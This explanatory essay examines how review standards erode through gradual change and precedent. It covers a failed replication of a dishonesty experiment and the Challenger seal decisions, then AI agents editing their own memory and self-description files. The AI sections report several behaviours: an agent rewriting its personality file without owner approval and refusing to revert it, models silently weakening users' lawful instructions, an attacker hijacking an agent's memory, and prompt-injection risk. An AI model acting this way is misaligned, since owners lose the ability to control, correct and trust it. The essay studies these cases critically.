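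Neither measure shows whether approvers noticed the estimates rising. People may take longer over a surprising number, such as a sudden jump, whether or not they suspect fraud. They can also notice estimates rising without thinking of it as cheating, particularly since a guess of $14 could be an honest mistake. A separate group of 36 people did rate the less accurate estimates as less ethical, but the correlation was moderate (0.43). Gino and Bazerman acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate failing to notice a change from failing to regard it as unethical. Asking approvers whether the estimates had gone up would have been more direct, but the published procedure includes no such question.

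### The failed replication

Bazerman's change of mind appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who have published with Francesca Gino state who collected the data for each study and who still has them. In a message dated 25 February 2025, Bazerman reports having taken part in a direct replication of "a representative study" from the paper, which did not confirm the original results, and adds, "I have lost faith in the paper's claims". Bazerman refers readers elsewhere for the details. Without the message specifying which of the four experiments the team repeated, how many people took part or how large a difference they found, readers cannot tell from it whether the effect vanished or shrank.

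According to Bazerman's answers on the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. He said he never had access to the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

Six of Gino's co-authors, including Bazerman, created the site after Harvard University put Gino on leave in June 2023. According to Many Co-Authors, Harvard had investigated for 18 months and asked for four articles to be retracted over concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, had sent Harvard a report on four studies and later published its evidence. The penny-jar paper is not one of the four articles, and Bazerman does not allege in his message that anyone tampered with its data. A replication can fail without any misconduct, for example because the original result was a fluke or the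 effect depends on details of the setting.

This replication is easily confused with *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025), which also failed to confirm an earlier result and also had Bazerman as one of the replicators. That result was about whether a decision's outcome affects people's judgments of how ethical the decision was, so it has no bearing on gradual change.

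Four experiments with 363 participants all gave results in the same direction, but they do not count as four independent findings against one failed replication. The same two researchers used nearly the same procedure each time, and the one who has spoken about the data cannot check them. Bazerman had every reason to defend the paper but abandoned it after seeing the new results. Citing the 52% and 24% as evidence about reviewers would be a mistake, but a single replication of unstated size cannot establish that gradual decline makes no difference.

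### People who cheat in small steps

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) concluded from four experiments in *The Slippery Slope* that people cheat more themselves when the temptation grows gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of these experiments, in which 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. The researchers used hidden codes on the sheets to identify who had taken too much. One group could earn 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another group earned nothing until the third round, when the rate was $2.50, and the last group could earn $2.50 throughout. Students whose pay rose in steps cheated at about twice the rate of the others.

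Welsh and colleagues think this happens because people find small offences easy to justify, and justifying one makes it easier to justify a slightly larger one. They also found a possible remedy. The effect disappeared when participants thought about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat.

Köbis and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the opposite pattern in four experiments. People were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when the opportunity came all at once than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. Neither money nor people's opinions of the acts explained the difference. The results may differ from those for the maths problems because the students' reward for cheating grew from round to round, whereas Köbis and colleagues held the payoffs constant and varied how people arrived at the serious offence.

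More recent results again link gradual change to dishonesty. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which some people who cheated repeatedly began to cheat all the time. Gradual change made this more likely, and drawing people's attention to their own self-interested actions made it less likely.

Suh and Sweeney's *Boiling the Frog Slowly* analysed the accounts of financial executives who had become involved in fraud, and most described a series of small steps. These accounts are weak evidence about causes, because someone looking back on a fraud may prefer a story in which no single decision was decisive. Interviews with people who committed fraud also leave out everyone who took one small step and stopped.

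None of this applies directly to reviewers, who judge someone else's steps and, unlike the person who cheats, may neither gain from each act nor have to live with having done it. But the two roles overlapped in the penny-jar experiment. An approver who signed for $11.21 in round four had made a false declaration, perhaps without realising it, and rejecting $11.58 in the next round would have meant doubting their last signature. An owner who approved "Send routine email. Ask before sending anything important" is in a similar position when the next version of the rule arrives, because the objection to the new version applies partly to the old one. A reviewer who takes over the file has no earlier approvals to defend.

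### Auditors who read about a broken rule

Professional auditors took part in one experiment on minor misconduct. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, first studied people in the role of a company's financial controller, using 65 practising controllers and 69 executive MBA students. Participants read about a consumer goods company with leftover mugs and polo shirts. They decided whether to give these to employees as year-end gifts, against company policy, or let them go to charity or recycling. They also considered how much the company should set aside for warranty claims, where a low figure would let it meet its profit target. Half made the gift decision before considering the warranty claims, and half made it afterwards.

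Among the 94 people who chose to break the gift rule, Rose and colleagues found no evidence that breaking it first made them readier to understate the warranty cost, as it should have if small offences lead to large ones. When the chief financial officer (CFO) in the story was kind and relaxed about targets, the order of the two decisions made no clear difference. When the CFO was harsh and pushed for results, those who had broken the rule first leaned less towards understating the cost. To encourage honest answers, the researchers asked what "other controllers" would do, so the responses measure only indirectly how participants themselves would behave.

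About 80 senior auditors from two of the Big Four accounting firms then read the same story as outsiders. The controller had already recorded the low warranty figure. Some auditors learned that the controller had given away the mugs and shirts, and others that the controller had decided not to. The two groups rated the risk of fraud almost the same on a scale from 0 to 7, at 4.7 if the controller had broken the rule and 4.6 if not.

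This result does not support the penny-jar experiment. The auditors read about a single minor breach that had nothing to do with the accounts, and nobody showed them a series of steps or compared a slow decline with a sudden one. They may also have been right to ignore the breach. Giving unwanted mugs to colleagues is weak evidence of a person's willingness to falsify a profit figure, and in the experiment with controllers it did not predict more misreporting.

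The auditors did respond to the CFO's manner, rating the risk of fraud at about 5.2 when the CFO was harsh and 4.0 when the CFO was kind. But the controllers and students had been more inclined to misreport under the kind CFO, possibly because people will bend rules to help a boss they like. Harshness is a familiar warning sign, and in this scenario it misled the auditors. An owner who looks for hostile or secretive language in an agent's file could be misled in the same way, because every version of the email rule is polite and open about what the agent will do.

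Psychologists have therefore not resolved the accountant's case. There appears to be no sound experiment showing whether people watching others will accept a slow decline more readily than a sudden one.

### What a reviewer gains by approving

The payments in the penny-jar experiment illustrate a conflict of interest that exists whether or not the results hold up. Suppose an approver is certain that an estimate E is false. Approving it earns 4% of E, and a one-in-ten chance of losing $5 costs 50 cents on average. If approvers keep their commission when they pay the penalty, approving a known falsehood is profitable when

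0.04 × E > 0.10 × $5, or E > $12.50.

In the gradual group, approving a false estimate lost a few cents on average through round seven and made money from round eight onwards. Approving a $14 estimate earned about six cents. The penalty was the same for every false estimate while the commission kept growing, so the most inflated estimates were the most profitable to approve.

Approval was even more attractive when the approver was unsure. An approver who thought a $14 estimate had an even chance of being acceptable could expect to earn 56 cents and lose 25 by approving it. Under the scheme that paid $1 for each correct decision, the same approver would have had no financial reason to prefer either answer. If a slow decline leaves reviewers less sure that anything is wrong, those who benefit from approving will therefore let more of it through, even if they notice problems as well as anyone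 else.

In the published results, approvers on commission accepted nearly twice as many false estimates as those on a fixed fee, after both gradual and sudden changes. The arithmetic predicts a difference in that direction, but the figures come from the paper that Bazerman no longer stands by, so they are weak evidence of how strong the effect is. Gino and Bazerman also cite earlier work that found auditors complicit in clients' misconduct because accounting firms that report it risk losing the client's business.

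An agent's owner earns no commission for approving an edit but can still benefit from it. If answering the agent's questions about email takes ten minutes a day, the rule "Send email and report afterwards" saves about five hours a month. The owner gets that time immediately, while a harmful email might come a year later or never. The owner also decides whether the edit is acceptable. In a company, the reviewer may work for the team that needs the agent to keep running, in which case rejecting an edit can take up colleagues' time as well.

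More frequent checks would have removed the financial incentive to approve estimates known to be false. If the computer had checked one estimate in five, approving a known falsehood would have paid only above $25, and every estimate in the experiment was lower. For an agent's file, a second person who gains nothing from the agent's extra freedom could re-examine a random sample of the owner's approvals. The owner would need to learn the results soon afterwards, whereas the approvers in the experiment learned theirs only after their last decision.

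## The space shuttle's damaged seals

Unlike the approvers in the penny-jar experiment, who judged a rising series of estimates in one sitting, the engineers and managers responsible for the space shuttle's booster rockets judged damaged seals for more than four years and recorded their reasons. On 28 January 1986 a seal in *Challenger*'s right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, traced how NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had come to accept the damage.

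### From no damage to acceptable damage

Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between the cases, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. The second ring was a backup for the first. Another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

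Engineers doubted the design before the shuttle flew. In 1977 they pumped water into a case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of pressing together. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable, but Thiokol did not believe the gap would cause significant problems. In 1980 NASA listed the joint as a critical part with a backup, although according to the same entry nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure passed 40% of its expected maximum.

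| Date | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight. | No review before the next flight considered it. |
| 1982 | Tests convinced Marshall's managers that the second ring was not a dependable backup. | NASA reclassified the joint in December, then waived its rule requiring a backup in March 1983. |
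| February 1984 | One flight had erosion in two joints. | NASA kept flying, because a ring with more damage than the predicted maximum had sealed in the laboratory. |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed first rings on the coldest launch so far, and heat had reached a second ring. | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". |
| June 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second ring had eroded too. | NASA imposed a launch constraint in July and waived it for every later flight. |
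| December 1985 | Damage had continued through the autumn. | Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, and a tracking entry marked it closed five days before *Challenger*'s launch. |

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had the authority to impose the launch constraint and to waive it. He testified that a constraint meant presenting the latest damage at the review before each flight and checking that it was within past experience. He also said the entry marking the problem closed was an error.

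The safety margin in 1984 was only about 5%. Thiokol predicted that erosion could reach 0.090 inches, and its laboratory test had shown that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing. The nozzle ring that eroded by 0.171 inches lost nearly twice the predicted maximum. The prediction had assumed that the first ring would seal.

Managers blamed that failure on a leak test that was too weak. Technicians checked the rings before launch by applying air pressure to the joint. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and during launch hot gas shot through them onto the rings. The share of flights with damage in a nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and to 88% after the second. Both organizations knew of this side effect and accepted it to be sure the rings could seal.

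The standard for flight loosened, but damage in the joints between the cases did not increase steadily like the estimates in the penny-jar experiment. The erosion on the second flight was the deepest ever found in those joints on a recovered booster. One member of the Commission suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight had come to allow more damage as experience of damage grew, and Mulloy agreed, at least about the ring that had failed to seal.

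### Each decision as a precedent

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In Vaughan's account, engineers find something they did not expect, such as a burnt ring. They record it as a possible danger, analyse it and formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies and returns. When they find the next burnt ring, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted, not with the original expectation of no damage. An organization can follow a careful procedure every time and still end up far from its own standard.

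The reviews in early 1985 followed this pattern. After the January launch, Mulloy asked for a summary of every earlier case of erosion, and Thiokol produced its most detailed analysis yet. In an 18-page briefing at an intermediate review, Thiokol warned that cold made gas more likely to pass a ring. By the top-level review later in February, only one page was left, which justified the risk by "limited exposure and redundancy", cited the review of a 1984 flight, and left out temperature. NASA had officially stopped counting on that redundancy more than two years earlier.

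Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* explains why the warnings did not break the pattern. Almost any result could support another launch. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had solved the problem. Very bad damage seemed to have a freak cause that was unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, described the weather before the January 1985 launch as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. When damage became frequent, engineers took its regularity as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

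Each safe return also seemed to be evidence that the risk was small. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Successful flights are some evidence of safety, but weaker than they seem. If every launch carried a 4% risk of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96^24, or about 38%. Twenty-four successes are strong evidence only against risks above roughly 12% a flight, and they are even weaker evidence about a launch in conditions that none of the 24 had faced.

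### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time on 28 January. Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier flight. According to testimony to the Commission, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in a teleconference with NASA the evening before. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned that cold rubber is harder and might move too slowly to seal the joint.

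Thiokol had tested the effect of temperature on the seals in 1985 by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart, roughly as the joint would open. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, was "appalled" by this recommendation but refused to recommend launching against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a limit. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer, and a senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About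 half an hour later they recommended launching, although by Boisjoly's account no engineer had spoken in favour.

Lund told the Commission that the burden of proof had reversed that evening and that he had not realised it until days later. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its motors were ready to fly. This time its managers had looked for proof that the motor would fail and found none.

The proposed limit of 53°F was also based on precedent, not on the design. It came from the coldest flight so far, on which the rings had suffered some of their worst damage. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, could see why NASA disputed it. But he understood the motor to be qualified only down to 40°F, and could not see how NASA could accept a launch below that. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. This older,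 fixed standard did not settle the argument because McDonald and Mulloy disagreed about what it covered.

### An incomplete chart of damage and temperature

Thiokol's engineers had trouble showing that cold had caused the earlier damage. When Boisjoly cited the cold launch of January 1985, someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left much more soot, but admitted he had no further data to quantify the concern.

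According to the Commission, the managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage. Seven flights had damage in the joints between the cases, four of them at 63°F or below and three at 70°F or above. A chart of those seven shows no obvious connection between damage and temperature. The connection appears only when the undamaged flights are included. The table uses the Commission's records of the 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters and counts signs of overheating as damage.

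| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Damage between the cases | Damage between the cases or at the nozzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 | 10 |

The Commission concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F and that a careful analysis would have revealed the link between temperature and damage. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 0.4% chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damaged seals between the rocket's case segments. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen after the data were known.

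It is harder to say whether a full chart should have stopped the launch. The connection between cold and damage is much weaker in the last column, because nozzle rings often burned in warm weather. The Commission had good reason to leave them out, since *Challenger*'s fatal leak was in a joint between two cases, but the participants that night did not know which joint would fail. All four cold flights also came after NASA had strengthened the leak test for the joints between cases. The pattern still holds among flights with the stronger test, with damage on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones.

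NASA's managers also had counterexamples from ground tests, in which Thiokol had fired three motors at 40°F to 49°F without any damage to the rings. But technicians had assembled those motors horizontally, and Mulloy and a member of the Commission agreed that someone had smoothed the putty before the tests. Nobody smoothed it before a flight, so the tests were a poor guide to how the putty and rings would behave together.

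Even a complete chart would have shown only how often rings were damaged, not how likely they were to fail. The deepest erosion in a joint between cases had occurred at 70°F, and no damaged ring had yet destroyed a shuttle. The Commission lists *Challenger*'s joint temperature as 31°F, 22 degrees below anything on the chart. An engineer could reasonably see that gap as a reason to wait, and a manager as a lack of data. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, a Columbia Magazine article based on an interview with Vaughan, reports that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA. Feynman observed at the hearings that Boisjoly could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held on *Challenger* itself.

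The chart would have made it very hard to show that the launch was safe, which Thiokol normally had to do, but it could not have proved that the launch would end in disaster. Its value would therefore have depended on who had the burden of proof.

### Mistake or misconduct

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes checking the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's own procedures and discovering, in the thirteenth month of the project, that all three had complied. Vaughan had chosen the accident as an example of misconduct by an organization. Many people, including Vaughan at first, took the Commission's report to mean that managers under pressure to launch had knowingly broken the rules.

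Vaughan then reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using sources that included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that NASA always halted flights to fix problems it regarded as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. NASA's managers would hardly have done that if they had put the schedule before safety regardless of the danger. They also believed that by following every rule they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

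But following the rules does not prove that managers thought a launch was safe, especially when the rules let one person waive a constraint for flight after flight. The Commission's record also shows that some of the people who knew the rings best never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's management about a "very real fear" of losing a flight. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" He later told colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem. Brian Russell, also of Thiokol, told the Commission that he had proposed closing the problem before the repair was finished "because I was asked to do it."

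By late 1985 NASA and Thiokol did not share a belief that the rings were safe, so such a belief cannot be the whole explanation. Rank also mattered. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer, against the views of their engineers. None of the four most senior officials it asked, including the launch director, had heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

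Vaughan attributes such gaps to "structural secrecy", meaning that senior officials depended on summaries from the project teams and could not easily see how serious a problem was. This fits the briefing that shrank from 18 pages to one. It also fits Mulloy's reasons for not telling superiors about the teleconference, that no launch rule had been broken and that the matter belonged at Mulloy's level. It explains less well why Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who were in the same room. Vaughan's account is more convincing for the early years, when most people involved seem to have believed the analyses, than for the evening before the launch.

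Hindsight is also a problem. Vaughan notes that every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, and NASA must have accepted most of them without losing a shuttle. Engineers often learn from experience that an unexpected result is harmless. To find out how dangerous it is to rely on precedent, researchers would have to study the accepted anomalies that never caused an accident as well as the two that did.

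### What the engineers saw and what they compared it with

Change blindness does not explain why the engineers let the damage continue. They measured the erosion to a thousandth of an inch, photographed the soot and analysed it chemically. They also saw the whole series at least once, when Thiokol and Marshall listed every earlier case of erosion in an August 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters. The briefing recommended faster work on a repair but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged the same history detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

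The presenters at the briefing asked how much damage the rings could survive. They did not compare that history with the original requirement, which allowed no damage.

There were other failures besides acceptance. Reviewers who justified a flight by citing the 1984 decision made a reference failure, because they were comparing new damage with a standard that had already shifted. Senior officials who had never heard of the launch constraint could not accept or reject it. Since nobody had compared all the flights by temperature, even the engineers who suspected the cold had not seen how consistent the pattern was.

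The case is also not good evidence that people miss gradual change more easily than sudden change. The worst findings of 1985 were abrupt, and people noticed them. Boisjoly said the soot in January was far more significant than any before it, and Mulloy called the erosion of a second ring in a nozzle joint "new and significant". They responded with tests, a task force and a launch constraint, but the flights continued.

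### Foam strikes and AI systems

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and managers had come to accept it. A few days after the accident the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, discounted foam as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA had tolerated foam problems "without sufficient engineering justification".

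NASA had known about the earlier pattern. The Rogers Commission had warned in 1986 that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks because they "got away with it last time", and Vaughan's book had been in print for seven years. After *Challenger*, NASA had also begun to record all anomalies, analyse trends and let engineers take part in every level of review.

In Vaughan's view, these changes failed because the Commission mostly blamed individuals and procedures and left the pressure of budgets and schedules in place. NASA also never gave its new safety office the independent authority the Commission had asked for. Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal reported that the Board had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. The Board's support for Vaughan's theory is not fully independent, though, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of its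 report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes at length in *10th December 2025*. Rehberger argues that companies let language models take consequential actions even though the models do not follow instructions reliably, and that attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in text a model reads (prompt injection). Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their checks or stop having people review the output, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. This argument closely resembles Feynman's point about Russian roulette, and past success may be even less reassuring here because attackers can change their methods. But Willison noted in the same post that there had been no headline-grabbing cases of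 prompt injection causing real economic harm. The quoted passage also lacks a record, like the one investigators had for the rings, of a company's standard changing from one decision to the next. Some companies may never have had a stricter standard, in which case they are taking a risk but not normalizing a deviance.

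## An AI agent's notes and description of itself

Investigators could trace how NASA's standard for damaged seals had changed because engineers and managers had recorded their decisions. An AI agent's files can provide an even fuller record, since software can save every version. But an owner has a lot of text to review, and the agent writes most of it.

### Appending, merging and rewriting

An agent running on OpenClaw changes its files in three main ways. It adds entries to a dated log as it works. From time to time it condenses the logs into MEMORY.md, a long-term memory file that NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* (a guide to running OpenClaw in an isolated environment) describes as distilled from the daily notes. It can also rewrite a whole file, and Shapira, Wendler and colleagues point out in *Agents of Chaos* that this includes the agent's own operating instructions.

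Appended entries are the easiest to review because the old text stays in place and the owner can resume where they stopped reading. OpenClaw's daily logs are append-only by convention, but according to Shapira and colleagues, the agent can modify all of these files, so older entries may have changed.

Merging is harder to check. Suppose the agent with the email rule logs that its owner, who was boarding a plane, told it to send a thank-you note without showing a draft. A week later it condenses the entry to "Owner is happy for thank-you notes to go out unchecked." The new line reads well and has some basis in the log, but it turns an exception into a standing permission, and the owner would have to go back to the log to notice. If the agent rewrites its notes completely, a diff marks almost every line as changed, so it no longer helps the owner find the change that matters.

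OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information just before compressing a long conversation. Under OpenClaw's default instructions, the agent should also maintain its memory every few days, and it may reorganise its memory files, update MEMORY.md and commit its own changes to version control without asking. The SOUL.md template, however, includes an instruction to tell the user when the agent changes that file. An owner who relies on these messages may therefore hear about edits to the self-description but not to the notes.

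An agent can make a great many edits to its files. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran several OpenClaw agents while 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave. Three of the agents made 707 edits to text files in 22 days, including 71 to MEMORY.md (Agents of Chaos, *Memory Dashboard*, 2026). They averaged about 11 edits each per day, so an owner who reviewed one such agent monthly would have more than 300 edits to check. Many of the 707 edits were to essays and task lists that had little to do with the agents' rules, and an agent that nobody is attacking may make fewer edits.

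The dashboard also documents one abrupt change. On 11 February an attacker took over the identity of an agent called Ash, which rewrote its entire MEMORY.md twice within ten minutes. After the second rewrite, the file still gave the agent's name as "Amber", and the attacker still controlled what the memory contained. The agent became Ash again in a later session, but the researchers' records contain no rewrite of MEMORY.md from that session.

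### What an owner can see and restore

Owners do not need special skills to read any of this. OpenClaw describes a control panel where they can preview and edit the agent's files. To recover earlier versions, they need a backup. OpenClaw recommends git, a program that stores successive versions of a folder, and automatically sets up a repository for each new agent if git is already installed. But a repository contains only the versions that have been committed to it, and under the default instructions the agent may be the one committing them.

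Without a backup, the whole history can be lost. NVIDIA warns that an agent's files survive a restart of its isolated environment, but deleting the environment destroys them permanently.

An owner with a complete git history can list every edit to a rule, see the exact wording before and after, and restore any version. But the history doesn't show which of 300 edits deserves attention, and a commit message written by the agent is only the agent's description of what it did.

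### An agent that rewrote its personality file

The best-known story of an agent changing its own description is about Hazel, which posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Live in the Future's *One AI Agent Rewrote Its Own Personality 12 Times in a Month*, Hazel noticed a rule in its description file, SOUL.md, that it had no record of receiving from its owner. It began each session by computing a hash of its files, a short code that changes whenever a file does. Over 30 days SOUL.md changed 14 times, and the owner made only two of those edits.

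M-CARE's *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026), a case report on the same agent, describes an audit with different totals. The audit covers 23 edits in four weeks, four of which the owner had requested. The agent attributed 11 of the other edits to the popularity of its posts, five to security problems and three to its own reflection. The report also follows one instruction through four stages.

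| Week | Instruction in SOUL.md | What the agent said had prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Be helpful and accurate." | Standard text |
| 2 | "Have opinions. You are allowed to disagree." | An opinionated post scored three times the average |
| 3 | "Be genuinely helpful, not performatively helpful." | A complaint about flattery spread widely |
| 4 | In Chinese: speak in a gentle, cute and natural way | Posts in two languages drew 40% more comments |

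If this is right, the agent came to aim at charm instead of accuracy because it kept whatever its audience rewarded, and nobody decided on that change. M-CARE adds that the agent chose not to undo the edits, on the grounds that the old wording would make it less interesting and less effective.

The story is an anecdote, and both versions depend on the agent's reports about itself. People can fairly easily post on Moltbook under an agent's name, and can also steer an agent towards posts that will attract attention. M-CARE considers the evidence unusually strong because a diff objectively records what changed, but it does not record why, and the agent supplied the reasons afterwards. People in the choice-blindness experiments fluently explained why they had chosen photographs they had actually rejected, and there is no reason to trust an agent's explanations more.

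The explanations look doubtful because the wordings given for weeks 2 and 3 are nearly identical to lines in OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md. The wordings may have come from there, regardless of what happened to the posts.

The case also doesn't show that a human reviewer misses small steps. The four stages in M-CARE's report have almost no words in common, so an owner who compared any two of them would have seen the difference at once, although Live in the Future says that the additions were too small for any single diff to raise an alarm. Neither account says that the owner read the file during those weeks and overlooked a change, and an owner who never opens a file will miss abrupt edits as well as gradual ones.

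Live in the Future calculates a rate of one unauthorised change every two and a half days and argues that such drift accelerates. It also acknowledges that nobody has validated the audit and that its figures cannot simply be multiplied with those from other studies. The rate is based on twelve edits by one agent, some of which may have been improvements, so it cannot be taken as a rate for agents in general.

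### Rare, severe errors in edited documents

An agent with no tendency to change its aims can still damage a text by making mistakes when it edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this for 19 language models in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They gave each model a real document and a reversible editing task, then had it undo the edit in a fresh session, which would restore the original if the model made no mistakes. In one task, the model split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then had to merge them back into a single ledger in date order.

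The researchers repeated such round trips ten times on each document, which makes 20 edits. After k edits, or k/2 round trips, the score was

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version the model has reconstructed, and sim is their similarity, reported here as a percentage. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate measure of similarity for each field so that harmless changes would not count. In a recipe, replacing 200 g of butter with 0.2 kg costs nothing, but replacing it with 800 g costs a lot.

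The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. In individual documents, the researchers called an error critical if a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical error | Share of loss from critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
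| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

The averages fall smoothly, but most individual documents did not decay that way. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 19 points on average, about 16.5 of them from critical errors. Only 38% of its runs had a critical error, so those runs must have lost around 43 points each to such errors. Small errors accounted for under three points on average across all runs. Most of its documents stayed nearly intact, and a minority were seriously damaged, often in one step.

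This problem differs from that of the email rule, which changed over five modest edits. If most of the damage arrives at once, a reviewer who compares each version with the last has a good chance of finding it, because the baseline hasn't had time to shift. But an error that is large on Laban and colleagues' scale may not look large to a reader. Weaker models mostly deleted content, and a file that has shrunk by half looks suspicious. The best models mostly altered content without removing it, which can be harder to notice. For example, a recipe may be complete and well formatted but list the wrong quantity of butter.

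Some of the results suggest that an agent's long notes are more at risk than a short self-description file. With GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens (some 750 words) kept 91% of their content after 20 edits, compared with 60% for documents ten times as long. Splitting, merging and classifying material caused more damage than local changes, and an agent does all three when it condenses its logs. The percentages do not apply directly to condensed logs, because a summary is supposed to lose detail, whereas these tasks required the model to preserve everything.

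Four of the models ended about six points lower on average when they had tools to read files, write files and run code. Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test and the tools as a simplified version of what commercial products use. It says that current products can reduce the damage by checking their own edits, but gives no figures.

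The 25% figure comes from models of early 2026, which companies have since replaced. Scores rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4 in 16 months, so the best current models would probably do better, but a web search found no repeat of the test on them. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark published in July, found a similar weakness in agents working on office documents. The agents often made edits that were plausible locally but lost track of the whole document, leaving outdated or misplaced parts behind.

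Newer models can also weaken or alter a user's instructions without mentioning it. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often this happened. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did it for 43% of the requests and its Claude Fable 5.2 for 30%. The other 13 models together did it for 6%. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models over 65 of these changes, they admitted substituting their own judgment in about three-quarters of cases.

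This experiment is relevant to how a rule first enters an agent's file, but it covered only first drafts and does not measure how well text survives repeated editing. If an owner asks the agent to write down "Always ask before sending email", version 0 may already contain an exception. That version would then be a poor baseline, even if the owner preserved it carefully.

### A restored description and a changed agent

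Tallam tested whether an agent's behaviour returns to what it was after its owner reverses an unwanted edit to its self-description. The original description told the agent to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. The edited version told it to be concise and decisive and to keep caveats to a minimum. While the edited version was in use, a simulated user repeatedly asked for quick, confident answers, and the agent decided which of these exchanges to store in its memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory unchanged.

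The agent answered five questions in each condition, such as whether to approve a contract with one vague clause when colleagues wanted to sign before the end of the quarter. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive, low-caveat style | Thoroughness | Fit with the current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
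| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The score for decisive style had gone up by five points, and after the restoration it was still 3.4 points above where it started. Tallam divides one by the other:

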